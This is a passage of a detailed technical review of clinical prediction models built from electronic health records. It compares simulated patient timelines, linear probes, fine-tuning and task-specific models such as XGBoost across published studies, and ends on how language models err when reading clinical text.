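Small errors can also build up during a long simulation, because each generated token becomes part of the history for the next. Suppose that one token in 1,000 is a diagnosis the patient would never receive. About 10% of timelines will contain at least one such mistake after 100 tokens, and 86% after 2,000. One mistake can then lead to others, since a false diagnosis of heart failure makes heart drugs and hospital stays more likely later in the timeline.

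A simulator of intensive care has both problems. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care*, generated 16 futures of 14 days for each of 670 patients. In the simulations, 44.2% of patients started breathing support, compared with 29.7% in reality. The gap between simulated and real patients also grew as the simulations went on. Generating 16 futures per patient instead of one cut the sampling error to a quarter, as the formula predicts, but generating more would not correct the overestimate of breathing support.

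The average simulated stay in intensive care was 2.92 days, close to the real average of 2.80. A hospital that checked only the length of stay would have missed the error in breathing support. Each outcome therefore needs its own comparison with real records, over the time horizon the hospital will use.

### Deaths, censoring and unfinished timelines

A timeline that reaches the end of the window without the outcome counts as a "no". Timelines that stop early need more care.

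If a simulated patient dies before the outcome happens, the timeline should also count as a "no", since the outcome can no longer happen. ETHOS, the earlier model that generates patients' futures from coded events, follows this rule. In *Zero Shot Health Trajectory Prediction Using Transformer* (Renc, Jia and colleagues, 2024), each simulation of the month after discharge stops at a readmission, a death or the 30-day mark, and the risk is the share of timelines that end in readmission. Curiosity has no death token, so its simulated patients cannot die. Their timelines may include strokes and hospital stays that the real patients would not live to have, which probably overstates long-term risks for the old and the very sick.

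Records also end because patients move away. *CEHR-XGPT* (2025), another event model, generated 50 timelines per patient and replaced any that reached an end-of-record token inside the window. This is reasonable if records end for reasons unrelated to health, but not if the token also marks deaths. In the earlier example, 20 of 100 people had a stroke and 40 died of something else first. Discarding those deaths would raise the estimated stroke risk from 20% to 33% (20 out of 60).

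Other timelines reach the length limit before the window ends. Curiosity's limit of 2,000 new tokens is longer than the average patient's whole record, so the unfinished timelines probably contain the most care. For complications of diabetes and similar tasks, Waxler and colleagues discarded unfinished timelines, which may remove some of the futures in which the patient is sickest and make the risk estimate too low.

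Their general formula keeps an unfinished timeline if the outcome has already happened and drops it otherwise. Suppose that 6 of 60 timelines contain a stroke, 44 reach two years without one, and 10 reach the token limit first. The formula drops those 10 and gives 6 out of 50, or 12%. If they had continued to two years, the estimate could have been anywhere from 10% (if none had a stroke) to 27% (if all did). The best solution is to keep generating until the window ends. For first diagnoses, Waxler and colleagues retried up to twice, and they left for future work a method that always finishes.

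The same problem affects the scoring of the predictions, because Waxler and colleagues did not explicitly account for censoring in the patients' real records.

### ETHOS and ARES

Renc and colleagues tested simulation on a much smaller dataset than Curiosity's. They trained their model, ETHOS, on 241,015 patients from MIMIC-IV, a public database from one Boston hospital, and tested it on another 26,758. ETHOS's tokens include deaths, blood pressure and the drugs nurses gave, all of which Curiosity lacks. However, it can process only 2,048 tokens at once.

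The researchers compared its AUROC with the best results they found in earlier studies:

| Outcome | ETHOS | Earlier study |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.921 | none cited |
| Death in intensive care | 0.927 | 0.918 |
| Death in intensive care, patients with sepsis | 0.889 | 0.762 |
| Return to intensive care | 0.807 | 0.820 |
| Return to intensive care after a brain haemorrhage | 0.667 | 0.736 |
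| Readmission within 30 days | 0.749 | 0.791 |

These comparisons are rough, because the earlier studies selected their patients differently and some used an older version of the database. The haemorrhage group had only 174 cases, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.40 to 0.84, so the model may have done no better than chance in this group.

Renc and colleagues also trained four readmission models on the same patients as ETHOS, and these models scored between 0.650 and 0.675. They used only data from the current hospital stay, while ETHOS also used the patient's earlier history, so some of ETHOS's advantage may come from having more information.

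ETHOS generated only 20 timelines per patient, so its risk estimates could take only 21 values. About 2% of patients died in hospital, and a patient with that risk would get an estimate of zero about two-thirds of the time. The researchers calculated AUROC from a smooth curve fitted to the few points they had, so the scores depend partly on the shape they assumed for the curve.

The Adaptive Risk Estimation System (ARES) turns ETHOS into a warning system for hospital patients. In *Foundation model of electronic medical records for adaptive risk estimation*, Renc, Grzeszczyk and colleagues (2025) added emergency-department records to the MIMIC-IV data, which gave 285,622 patient timelines. They used 90% of the timelines for training and validation and the rest for testing. They also raised the number of simulations to at least 100 per patient. ARES can repeat the simulations whenever a new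 entry arrives, so the estimates change during the stay.

The researchers tested how well ARES predicts four outcomes from the time of hospital admission: death in hospital (1.85% of cases), admission to intensive care (15.44%), an unusually long stay (9.01%), and any of the three (20.39%). They compared it with MEDS-Tab, which summarises the record in a table of counts, minimums, maximums and similar figures, then gives the table to XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees. ARES had a higher AUROC for all four outcomes.

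It also performed best on three emergency-department tasks: predicting hospital admission, death or transfer to intensive care within 12 hours, and a return visit within 72 hours. The comparison included several kinds of neural network and bedside scores such as the National Early Warning Score, but no other foundation models. All the data came from the same Boston hospital.

Renc and colleagues report that calibration curves supported the risk estimates and that Brier scores ranged from 0.01 to 0.14. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Low scores are easy to get for rare outcomes, so these figures are less impressive than they look. If 1.85% of patients die, giving every patient a 1.85% risk of death would score 0.018.

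ARES also sorts patients into five risk levels, each 20 percentage points wide. These levels are too coarse for the risk of dying in hospital, because a patient with a 1% risk and one with a 19% risk are both at level 1, although doctors would treat them very differently. The researchers had not yet formally tested ARES with clinicians, but they were designing simulations in which doctors would use it on de-identified cases.

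### Delphi-2M: event rates and waiting times

Shmatko and colleagues gave Delphi-2M a vocabulary of 1,256 diagnoses plus death, with sex, weight, smoking and alcohol as extra inputs. The model uses only the first occurrence of each diagnosis, so it can't predict a second heart attack or count hospital visits.

For each possible event j, the model gives a rate λⱼ per day. If the rates stay constant until the next event, then:

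P(next event is j) = λⱼ / (sum of all the rates)

P(event j within t days) = 1 − exp(−λⱼt)

Suppose a man's yearly rates are 0.01 for stroke, 0.03 for death and 0.16 for all other diagnoses combined. The total is 0.20, so his next event will come after five years on average and has a 5% chance of being a stroke. The second formula gives a one-year stroke risk of 1.0% without any simulation.

That shortcut works less well over long periods. It gives a 20-year stroke risk of 18%, but this counts some strokes that would come after his death. Accounting for the chance that he dies first lowers the risk to 14%. That figure still assumes constant rates, but the rates rise with age and after each new diagnosis.

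Simulation can allow for this. The procedure draws a random waiting time for each possible event, adds the earliest event to the patient's history, and recalculates the rates. Shmatko and colleagues also inserted "no event" tokens about once every five years to update the rates as the patient ages, even when she stays healthy.

Delphi-2M was trained on data from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a research project that recruited about half a million volunteers, and validated on another 100,639. It has 2.2 million parameters, far fewer than Curiosity. Its average AUROC was 0.76 for predicting the next diagnosis and 0.70 for diagnoses ten years ahead. These scores compare people of the same sex and similar age, so they don't reward the model for ranking older people above younger ones. Its predicted rates also closely matched the observed rates.

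Delphi-2M predicted cardiovascular disease and dementia about as well as the risk scores doctors use, and it predicted death better than standard indices. A single HbA1c measurement predicted diabetes better than the model did.

The researchers then tested the model, without retraining, on 1.93 million Danes aged 50 to 80. They used records up to the start of 2016 to predict diagnoses made in 2017. The year's gap kept illnesses already under investigation from making the task too easy. The average AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 for a similar test in UK Biobank. This is good evidence that the learned patterns also hold outside Britain, especially since the Danish records lacked data on weight, smoking and alcohol. But AUROC does not measure whether the predicted rates were right for Denmark.

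Shmatko and colleagues also simulated one future for each of about 63,600 people, starting at age 60. The simulated disease rates at ages 70 to 75 closely matched the real ones. For individuals, only 17% of the simulated diagnoses were correct in the first year and less than 14% after 20 years. Predictions based on age and sex alone were correct 12% to 13% of the time. Simulations like these are more useful for planning a region's health services than for telling a 60-year-old which diseases to expect.

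Some of Delphi-2M's predictions also reflect how UK Biobank collected its data. Hospital records were not available for everyone, and 93% of septicaemia cases came from hospitals. The model predicted a rate of septicaemia eight times higher for people with any other hospital record. Part of this difference may be real, since people who have been in hospital are often sicker, but part comes from missing records.

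UK Biobank volunteers are also wealthier and more often white than the general population. Most joined between the ages of 40 and 70, and none could have died before joining, which distorts the model's estimates of mortality at younger ages. There is little data on people over 80. The researchers also warn against treating the links between diseases as causes, so these links can't be used to answer "what if" questions about treatment.

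### Reading risk from the model's probabilities

Reading a risk directly from the model's output is fast and has no sampling error. This is possible with ETHOS when a token has a fixed place in the record. For example, a severity score always follows admission to intensive care, so Renc and colleagues could estimate the score from the probabilities at that position. Their estimates were wrong by 1.5 points on average, on a scale from 0 to 24.

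For most outcomes, nobody knows where in the future record the token will appear, and the probability that it comes next is a poor guide to whether it will appear within five years. Solo and colleagues therefore combine simulation with direct reading. Ordinary counting records only whether the outcome appeared in a timeline. Their two methods also use the probability that it would appear at each step:

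- **SCOPE** adds up these probabilities until the outcome appears or the window ends.
- **REACH** blocks the outcome from appearing, then calculates the chance that it would have appeared at least once.

Suppose the outcome had a 1%, 2% and 0.5% chance of appearing at three steps in a timeline, but never appeared. Counting gives 0 for this timeline. SCOPE gives 3.5%, and REACH gives 1 − (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.995), also about 3.5%. If the chances were 40%, 50% and 30%, SCOPE would give 120%, which is impossible for a probability, while REACH would give 79%.

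Averaged over many timelines, SCOPE and REACH both give the same answer as counting. Solo and colleagues proved that REACH never has a larger sampling variance than counting with the same number of timelines. SCOPE has no such guarantee, but it can reuse one set of timelines for any number of outcomes. REACH has to generate a new ending for each timeline in which the outcome appeared.

The researchers tested both methods on 11 outcomes in MIMIC-IV and 10 at the University of Chicago. They measured how many tokens each method needed to stay within 0.01 of the AUROC from counting 100 timelines. The median reduction in tokens was between 2.5-fold and 3.4-fold. For dangerously high sodium in MIMIC-IV, SCOPE needed about 600 tokens per patient instead of 51,000, an 85-fold reduction. This reduction is so large partly because 100 timelines are too few for such a rare event, which makes their AUROC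 easy to match.

In MIMIC-IV, using the model's probabilities saved no computation when estimating the risk of admission to intensive care. By the time admission occurs in a simulated timeline, earlier tokens have usually made it almost certain, so the probabilities add little to a simple count of the timelines that include it.

Both methods require the outcome to be a single token. Curiosity splits most diagnoses into two or three tokens and defines many diseases by a list of codes, so its developers would have to add special outcome tokens before using either method. Both methods also estimate the model's own probability of the outcome, so they cannot correct that probability if it is wrong.

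### Whether clinicians can learn from a simulated timeline

Waxler and colleagues argue that doctors can study individual timelines to understand how the model arrives at its predictions, which is partly true. If most of the simulated readmissions are for planned surgery, doctors can see that the 20% estimate is not a 20% chance that the patient will get worse. A timeline with an impossible sequence of events can also reveal a fault in the model.

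But a believable timeline does not explain the estimate. Suppose a doctor opens one of the 12 timelines with a readmission and reads that the patient gained weight, developed heart failure and came back on day 19. The story makes medical sense, but it would make just as much sense if only 2 of the 60 timelines had contained a readmission. It also doesn't show which parts of her history raised the risk. Each timeline is one random draw from a vast number of possible timelines. Li and colleagues found that 99.8% of the timelines generated by their intensive-care simulator were unique.

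Finding out what raised an estimate requires changing the input and rerunning the model. Shmatko and colleagues hid individual diagnoses and found that, for one participant, earlier digestive diseases had raised the predicted risk of pancreatic cancer 19-fold. ARES instead starts new simulations at successive points in the record and shows how the estimated risk changes after each entry.

In one ARES example, the estimated combined risk of death, intensive care or a long stay rose from 41% to 56% when a test for lactate, a sign of poor circulation, appeared in the record. It fell back once the result was known. The rise may be because doctors order this test when they are worried, but it could also be chance. With 100 timelines per estimate, the difference between two estimates has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The 15-point rise is only about twice that, and the example covers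 nearly 1,000 tokens, so chance could produce several jumps of this size.

Later in the same record, the estimated risk of intensive care rose to nearly 100% when a code for inserting a breathing tube appeared. This jump is too large to be due to chance, but the doctors had already acted. Renc and colleagues say that such rises show how ill the patient already was and come too late to guide treatment.

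## Fitting one pretrained model to many clinical tasks

A hospital can get predictions from a pretrained model by simulating timelines, training a linear probe, or fine-tuning the model. It may not need a general model, because an ordinary statistical model trained for one outcome often predicts that outcome just as well.

### Why pretraining can help with other tasks

Next-token prediction covers every entry in the vocabulary, so a model cannot do it well by learning about only one disease. For example, how long a woman has had type 2 diabetes and how well it is controlled affect her prescriptions, HbA1c results, eye examinations and hospital stays. A model that captures both will predict all of these entries better. The same information helps predict kidney failure, even if nobody trained the model to do that. Patients' habits of care are also useful for many predictions, since a patient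 who misses check-ups will have fewer entries of almost every kind.

A transformer stores what it has extracted from the record as a list of numbers, which it updates with each new token. *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records* (Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues, 2025) compared models that all used lists of 768 numbers. Nobody assigns meanings to these numbers, but if patients heading for kidney failure end up with similar lists, a simple classifier can learn to recognise them from a few examples.

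Further training on coded events can't recover information that is only in the clinical notes, so it should work badly for tasks that depend on that information. For those tasks, the hospital would need a model that can process text.

A missing token is less of a problem when it is for an outcome. Curiosity has no token for death, so it cannot simulate deaths. But a hospital that knows which of its patients died could train a classifier to predict death from Curiosity's representations of patient records, because those records include the illnesses that lead to death.

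Rare outcomes are also difficult because each token counts equally in training, so a disease that affects one patient in 10,000 has almost no effect on the loss. The model may then discard details that would have distinguished those patients from others. Developers sometimes remove rare diseases from the data. In *Zero-shot medical event prediction using a generative pretrained transformer*, Redekop, Wang and colleagues (2025) dropped every code that appeared in less than 0.1% of their database.

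### Zero-shot prediction, linear probes and fine-tuning

Unlike simulation, a linear probe passes the record through the model only once, then applies a logistic regression to the resulting numbers. With 768 numbers h₁ to h₇₆₈, the estimated risk is:

risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁h₁ + … + w₇₆₈h₇₆₈)))

Only the 768 weights and the constant b need training, which takes little computing. Fine-tuning adds a similar layer but also adjusts the model's parameters, about 120 million of them in the models that Jeanselme and colleagues tested. The fine-tuned model can therefore use information that the original representation left out, but it can also memorise chance patterns in a small training set.

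| | Labelled patients needed for training | Computing | If the developer updates the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | None | Many simulated timelines for every prediction | Retest each outcome |
| Linear probe | As few as 100 for a common outcome | One pass through the record for every prediction | Refit and retest each probe |
| Fine-tuning | Usually thousands | At least one training run per task, then one pass for every prediction | Repeat the fine-tuning and retest |

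All three approaches need labelled patients for testing, even zero-shot prediction, which uses no labels for training. If 1% of patients have an outcome, a hospital needs about 10,000 patients to find 100 cases. A probe needs retraining after the pretrained model is updated, because the 768 numbers it takes as input no longer represent the same things.

Zero-shot prediction is most useful for exploring many questions, or for questions with no labelled examples. If a hospital will ask the same question thousands of times a day, a probe is usually a better choice. It needs far less computation per prediction, and it avoids a problem with simulation, which gives thousands of patients a risk of exactly zero when the outcome is rare.

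Fine-tuning is worth trying when a probe falls short and there are plenty of labels, but it takes more than a single training run. Jeanselme and colleagues, for example, searched over 15 combinations of learning rates for each model and task. Waxler and colleagues suggest fine-tuning Curiosity to make predictions in a single pass instead of by simulation, and to predict outcomes outside its vocabulary, but all their published results are zero-shot.

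### Curiosity's results on 78 tasks

Waxler and colleagues compared Curiosity with three kinds of task-specific model: linear or logistic regression, XGBoost, and transformers trained from scratch. Each task-specific model could train on up to 5 million patient histories. That is far more than one hospital could supply, so these models may be stronger than those a hospital could build for itself. XGBoost was usually the best of the three. The researchers trained transformers for only some of the tasks, using at most 1.28 million examples for each transformer.

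Of the 78 tasks, 48 allow a reasonably direct comparison. The table shows how often the largest Curiosity model did better or worse than the best task-specific model, measured by AUROC for most tasks and by the average size of the error for number of visits and length of stay.

| Group of tasks | Better | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complications and HbA1c results in type 2 diabetes | 10 | 0 | 4 |
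| Complications in patients with high blood pressure | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Diagnoses in patients with high cholesterol (hyperlipidaemia) | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Acute episodes of a chronic disease | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| First diagnosis of a disease | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Number of inpatient, emergency and office visits in a year | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Length of hospital stay | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 1 | 0 | 0 |
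| **Total** | **24** | **2** | **22** |

Curiosity did better than the task-specific model on half of these tasks. That is impressive for a model that was not trained specifically for any of them, but it does not show that a general model is usually more accurate. Many of the differences are too small to matter. For cardiovascular disease within a year in patients with diabetes, for example, Curiosity scored 0.875 and the task-specific model 0.878.

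For readmission, the gap was larger, at 0.770 against 0.717. Curiosity also predicted acute episodes well in people with a chronic disease. For worsening heart failure, its AUROC was 0.827 against 0.788, and for sickle cell crises it was 0.913 against 0.886. Its AUROC was slightly lower for asthma attacks (0.832 against 0.835), but its PR-AUC was higher for all five diseases.

When predicting first diagnoses, Curiosity led in AUROC only for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. But its PR-AUC was higher for all six diseases, so it may be more useful to a clinic that can call in only a few people.

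#### Kidney disease and cardiovascular disease

Waxler and colleagues left open why Curiosity did worse for patients with high cholesterol. The choice of outcomes may partly explain it. All eight were cardiovascular: heart attack, stroke, chronic heart failure, and a broader group of diseases caused by narrowed arteries, each over one and three years. In the other two patient groups, Curiosity also did worse than the task-specific model on six of eight cardiovascular tasks, equalled it on one and did better on one. For worsening kidney disease in those same groups, it did better than the task-specific model on seven of eight tasks and equalled it on the other.

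So the weakness seems to have more to do with predicting cardiovascular disease than with patients having high cholesterol. This doesn't explain why cardiovascular disease is harder for Curiosity to predict.

The way the researchers prepared the data for XGBoost may explain the results for kidney disease. They gave it a count of each token in the patient's history, without the order. Since all tests share the same ten result tokens, these counts show that a patient had a kidney test and that some test result fell in decile 9, but not which test it came from. Doctors stage kidney disease largely by the results of kidney tests, so XGBoost lacked some of the most useful information. The counts also can't distinguish last month's heart attack from one ten years ago. With better inputs, XGBoost might narrow Curiosity's lead and beat it on more tasks.

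#### One-year and three-year predictions

Waxler and colleagues predicted 14 of the complications over both one and three years. For 13 of them, Curiosity did worse relative to the task-specific model over three years than over one. For diabetic eye disease, it was ahead by 0.009 over one year and behind by 0.008 over three. For progression from stage 3 kidney disease in patients with high blood pressure, its one-year lead of 0.040 disappeared over three years.

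This pattern could arise because errors build up during simulation, or because discarding unfinished timelines removes those in which the patient is sickest. The task-specific models avoid both problems because they predict the three-year outcome in one step. The results suggest that a hospital should be more cautious about using simulation to predict long-term risks, or try a probe or fine-tuning for them.

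#### Comparisons that favour Curiosity

The results for length of stay probably exaggerate Curiosity's advantage. Its average absolute error was 2.85 days, compared with 3.34 for the best task-specific model. Waxler and colleagues used the median of Curiosity's simulated stays, which is the best choice for minimising that error. But they trained the linear model to minimise squared error, which pushes predictions towards the mean, and a few very long stays make the mean much higher than the median. They also reported a larger lead for stays under seven days, with average errors of 1.24 days against 2.03, but nobody knows at admission which stays will be that short.

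The other 30 tasks are weaker evidence. In twelve of them, Curiosity predicted which diagnoses, tests, drugs and procedures would appear in a single encounter. The researchers compared it with a simple rule that repeats entries from the patient's past, not with a trained model. Curiosity did much better than this rule. For diagnoses at office visits, for example, its PR-AUC was 0.548, compared with 0.098 for the rule.

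The remaining 18 tasks tested whether Curiosity could tell similar diseases apart before diagnosis. Nine covered diseases of the liver, pancreas and bile ducts, and nine covered rheumatic diseases such as lupus. At the start of the visit when the patient was first diagnosed, Curiosity's AUROC was 0.818 for pancreatic cancer and 0.873 for alcoholic liver disease, but only 0.594 for acute pancreatitis, which usually comes on suddenly. The task-specific models scored between 0.438 and 0.609, so most were close to chance.

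Those low scores are weak evidence of what a specialised model could achieve. The researchers trained the task-specific models on patients with a much wider range of diagnoses, to reflect how a hospital might use them, but tested them only on patients with one of the nine diseases in each group. Distinguishing pancreatic cancer from knee pain is a different problem from distinguishing it from liver cancer, so a model trained on the narrower group would be a fairer comparison. Waxler and colleagues also point out that Curiosity's early warnings may reflect tests that doctors had already ordered because they suspected the disease.

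### Learning from few labels

The original argument for pretraining was that it reduces the need for labelled data. CLMBR, developed by Steinberg and colleagues in 2020, improved AUROC on several tasks, with the largest gains when there were few labelled patients. *MOTOR* (2023) extended the approach to predicting when events happen. Its developers pretrained on up to 55 million records and tested the adapted models on 19 tasks. They reported that MOTOR improved time-dependent concordance by 4.6% over the best earlier methods and needed up to 95% fewer labels.

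*The Shaky Foundations of Clinical Foundation Models* (2023) reviewed more than 80 models built from patient records and concluded that the usual tests gave little evidence of benefit to a health system. EHRSHOT, a benchmark from the same year, provided a common set of tasks for measuring how well models learn from few examples. Unlike many earlier tests, it used patient histories that were not limited to intensive care. These results are useful background, but they predate Curiosity and most of the models that hospitals might now consider.

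Jeanselme and colleagues ran a more recent and more demanding comparison, called FoMoH in an earlier version. They pretrained six models of similar size from scratch, separately on MIMIC-IV and on records from Columbia University's medical centre in New York, which has about 6.7 million patients. The 14 tasks were to predict death in hospital, readmission, long stays and 11 diseases. For each disease, they tested the models only on patients who already had a risk factor or related condition, because predicting that healthy 20-year-olds won't have a stroke is too easy to be useful.

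They then fitted linear probes on 100 to 100,000 labelled patients and compared them with logistic regression and boosted trees trained on summaries of the record, some of which included test values and several time windows. These summaries are richer inputs than the token counts Waxler and colleagues used.

With few labels, the best foundation model consistently beat the best competitor, except on rare conditions. The lead often shrank as the number of labels grew. With 100,000 labels, MOTOR had the best average rank for AUROC in both datasets. At Columbia, CEHR-GPT, a next-token model, also ranked above the best competitor, but the other four foundation models did worse than that competitor.

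MOTOR's success is some evidence for time-to-event training. But the six models also differed in the data they used and how they represented it. CEHR-GPT, for instance, had no laboratory tests in its input. So we can't tell from this comparison how much of MOTOR's lead came from its training objective.

MOTOR ranked patients best but was among the worst-calibrated foundation models, and with few labels the simpler models gave more reliable risk estimates. Poor calibration may not matter to a hospital that uses a probe only to rank patients, but one that offers treatment above a 10% risk should check the probe's estimates against real outcomes and correct them if necessary.

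#### Rare diseases and fine-tuning

The foundation models offered little advantage for ischaemic stroke and chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, each of which affected fewer than 1% of the patients tested. Jeanselme and colleagues suggest that pretraining may not capture such rare conditions. Small training sets are another likely cause. A random sample of 100 patients will contain, on average, less than one case of a disease this rare, so the probe may have none to learn from. Pretraining reduces the number of examples needed, but can't eliminate the need for them without simulation.

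The researchers also tried fine-tuning on three tasks where at least one foundation model had performed worse than a simpler model. Fine-tuning did not consistently close the performance gap, even with 100,000 labels. For stroke at Columbia, it improved neither MOTOR nor a Llama-based model. In MIMIC-IV, it made predictions of stroke and fatty liver disease worse.

Fine-tuning helped SurvivEHR much more than it helped Jeanselme and colleagues' model, but SurvivEHR's baseline used the next-event predictions directly, whereas Jeanselme and colleagues' baseline was a probe already trained on the task. A probe might also have achieved much of SurvivEHR's gain, which is another reason to try one before fine-tuning.

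### Zero-shot prediction compared with a probe

Redekop and colleagues tested both approaches on the same next-token model, using records from 2.4 million patients of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). They trained the model on data from before 2022 and tested predictions of 12 diseases, three and six months ahead, on data from 2022 onwards.

Their zero-shot method follows only the most probable path through the patient's future, whereas Curiosity draws many random timelines. At each step, it checks whether the disease is among the N most probable next tokens. A larger N finds more cases but also raises more false alarms. The method gives a yes or no rather than an estimated risk, so its calibration can't be checked.

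For comparison, the researchers trained a linear probe for each disease, although they call this fine-tuning. They set each probe to match the false alarm rate of the zero-shot method with N = 1.

| Disease, three months ahead | Cases found, zero-shot | Cases found, probe | False alarms among other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic ischaemic heart disease | 11.8% | 19.6% | 2.0% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 10.5% | 13.9% | 1.4% |
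| Depression | 5.4% | 9.6% | 2.0% |
| Stroke | 0.8% | 3.0% | 0.1% |
| Liver cancer | 3.5% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Lupus | 2.9% | 2.4% | 0.1% |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Across all 12 diseases, the probe found 7.2% of cases on average and the zero-shot method found 4.7%. Redekop and colleagues describe the differences as generally modest, which is true in percentage points, but the probe found about 1.5 times as many cases and nearly four times as many strokes. The zero-shot method did slightly better for liver cancer, lupus and rheumatoid arthritis. Both methods missed more than 80% of cases at these strict thresholds, so the comparison can't show which would be better at a threshold a clinic might use.

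With N = 20, the zero-shot method found 46% of liver cancers, with false alarms for 1.9% of other patients. The researchers consider this promising for screening. But suppose, generously, that 100 people in a population of 100,000 are about to be diagnosed. The method would find about 46 of them and raise about 1,860 false alarms, so only one in 41 people flagged would have liver cancer. That might be acceptable if the next step is a blood test, but not if it is a biopsy.

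The paper also reports identical results for chronic kidney disease and depression at N = 20, with 84.1% of cases found and 68.47% false alarms. The figures for at least one of these conditions are probably a mistake.

### Predicting cancer

Cancer screening is a harder test of usefulness because doctors already have simple rules for choosing whom to examine. *Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection* (Park, Pang and colleagues, 2026) compares such rules with predictions from patient records, using data from All of Us, an American research programme that combines volunteers' health records with genetic tests and surveys.

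They measured lift, the rate of cancer in the selected group divided by the rate in everyone. About 1% of participants carried a gene variant linked to pancreatic cancer, and this group had a lift of 4.7. An XGBoost model that selected the same number of people based on their past diagnoses had a lift of 15.3. Multiplying lift by the share of people selected gives the share of cancers found, so selecting carriers would find only about 5% of the pancreatic cancers, and the model only about 15%.

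The model did better than most, but not all, of the rules for eight cancers. For colorectal cancer, it was no better than selecting people by the screening age of 45 (a lift of 1.38 against 1.39). For stomach cancer, a family history of the disease had a higher lift than the model, although there were too few cases to be sure.

These results are for XGBoost, a task-specific model. Park and colleagues did not compare foundation models with the screening rules. They did compare two foundation models with XGBoost, using linear probes for 26 cancers. For the eight major cancers, the AUROCs three years before diagnosis were:

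| Cancer | XGBoost | CEHR-GPT | MOTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.866 | 0.883 | 0.901 |
| Prostate | 0.942 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Colorectal | 0.806 | 0.827 | 0.878 |
| Lung | 0.808 | 0.840 | 0.869 |
| Ovarian | 0.856 | 0.846 | 0.860 |
| Pancreatic | 0.732 | 0.796 | 0.845 |
| Liver | 0.878 | 0.914 | 0.933 |
| Stomach | 0.659 | 0.774 | 0.798 |

MOTOR scored highest for every cancer, but it had laboratory tests and other observations that XGBoost lacked. Comparing CEHR-GPT with XGBoost is fairer because both used the same types of data. CEHR-GPT scored higher than XGBoost for seven of the eight cancers, although their confidence intervals always overlapped. The largest gains were for stomach and pancreatic cancer, where XGBoost scored lowest. This fits the idea that pretraining helps most when there are few cases to learn from, as long as there are enough to train a probe.

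The breast cancer scores may be too high. A code for the absence of a breast was among the most important inputs to the XGBoost model, even three years before the supposed first diagnosis. Some of these women had probably already been diagnosed with breast cancer at a hospital whose records did not reach the database. This error could raise the scores of any model trained on the same labels.

### Choosing between a general and a task-specific model

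A hospital that wants to predict one common outcome and has tens of thousands of labelled patients should start with boosted trees. They take little computing power to train and run, and the results from Columbia suggest that a foundation model may add little with that much labelled data. If the hospital wants to predict 40 outcomes, many with only a few hundred labelled patients, a pretrained model with 40 probes is more attractive. It saves the work of designing inputs for each outcome, but the hospital still has to validate all 40 probes.

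The choice also depends on whether a suitable pretrained model exists. Jeanselme and colleagues used Columbia's labels to fit probes to a model pretrained at Stanford. The Stanford model did worse than both the same design pretrained at Columbia and the simpler models. A small hospital that cannot pretrain its own model may therefore gain nothing by borrowing one. Curiosity was pretrained on records from hundreds of health systems, which may make it easier to transfer, but Waxler and colleagues tested it on patients from those same systems.

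The hospital can find out which kind of model works better for each outcome by testing both on its own patients. The task-specific model should receive the values of test results and the timing of events, so that it does not lose because of poor inputs. The comparison should use the number of patients the clinic can follow up. If nurses can call 50 people a week, the hospital should compare how many of the 50 people on each model's list would have been readmitted, because a higher AUROC does not always mean a better list.

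Based on the published results, a hospital could reasonably use different models for different tasks, for example Curiosity to estimate readmissions and a task-specific model to estimate the risk of heart attack in patients with high cholesterol.

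## Using language models on clinical text

Doctors use language models to summarise long histories, look up a patient's last chemotherapy and draft discharge summaries. Much of this work depends on clinical notes, which event models like Curiosity leave out. The main danger is that a language model can write a false but believable statement about a patient.

### Predicting words instead of events

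Suppose a language model summarising a heart scan has written "The aortic valve shows". It might give "moderate" a 60% probability of being the next word and "severe" 30%. If the scan report describes severe narrowing, "moderate" is wrong even though it was more probable. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) tested Epic's summary tool at UC San Diego and found this kind of error in one summary, which confused moderate with severe narrowing of the aortic valve.

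A hospital can check the calibration of Curiosity's readmission estimates by counting how many patients return. A sentence about one patient's heart valve is either true or false, so someone has to compare it with the record. Word probabilities are a poor substitute for this check because a model can express the same fact in many ways, each with its own probability. If a language model writes "her risk of readmission is 20%", that figure is also generated text and isn't calculated from simulated timelines.

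Researchers can still get checkable predictions from a language model by asking it whether a particular event will happen. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) describes a model trained this way on hospital notes from MIMIC-III, an older version of the Boston database. However, other models wrote the questions and worked out the answers from the notes, so their mistakes could affect both the training and the test.

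### Three ways to build a clinical language model

The oldest approach is to train a model on hospital notes from scratch. GatorTron (2022) learned from about 90 billion words of mostly clinical text and did well at finding medical terms in notes. NYUTron (2023) learned to fill in hidden words in notes from NYU Langone Health, and its developers then fine-tuned it to predict readmission and other outcomes. Both models are better suited to classifying text than to writing it.

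A second approach is to train a general model further on medical material. Google's Med-PaLM, a general model with 540 billion parameters adapted to medical questions, was the first to reach a passing score on questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. It scored 67.6%, and its successor, Med-PaLM 2, scored 86.5%.

The third approach does not require the hospital to train a model on medical data. Instead, the hospital puts the patient's record into the prompt of a general model and asks a question. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, a system at Stanford that works this way. ChatEHR selects the relevant notes, test results and drug orders, and chooses a model according to the length of the record. If the record is too long for any single prompt, ChatEHR splits it into parts. The hospital can switch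 to a better model when one appears, which is harder with a model it has trained itself.

Recent comparisons give little reason to prefer a specialised model. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025), researchers had models reason step by step about clinical text, and another model, OpenAI's o3, looked for errors in the reasoning:

| Model | Unsupported claims | Important facts omitted |
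|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.7% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 23.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 25.4% | 3.0% |
| Me-LLaMA-70B (medical) | 27.5% | 87.8% |

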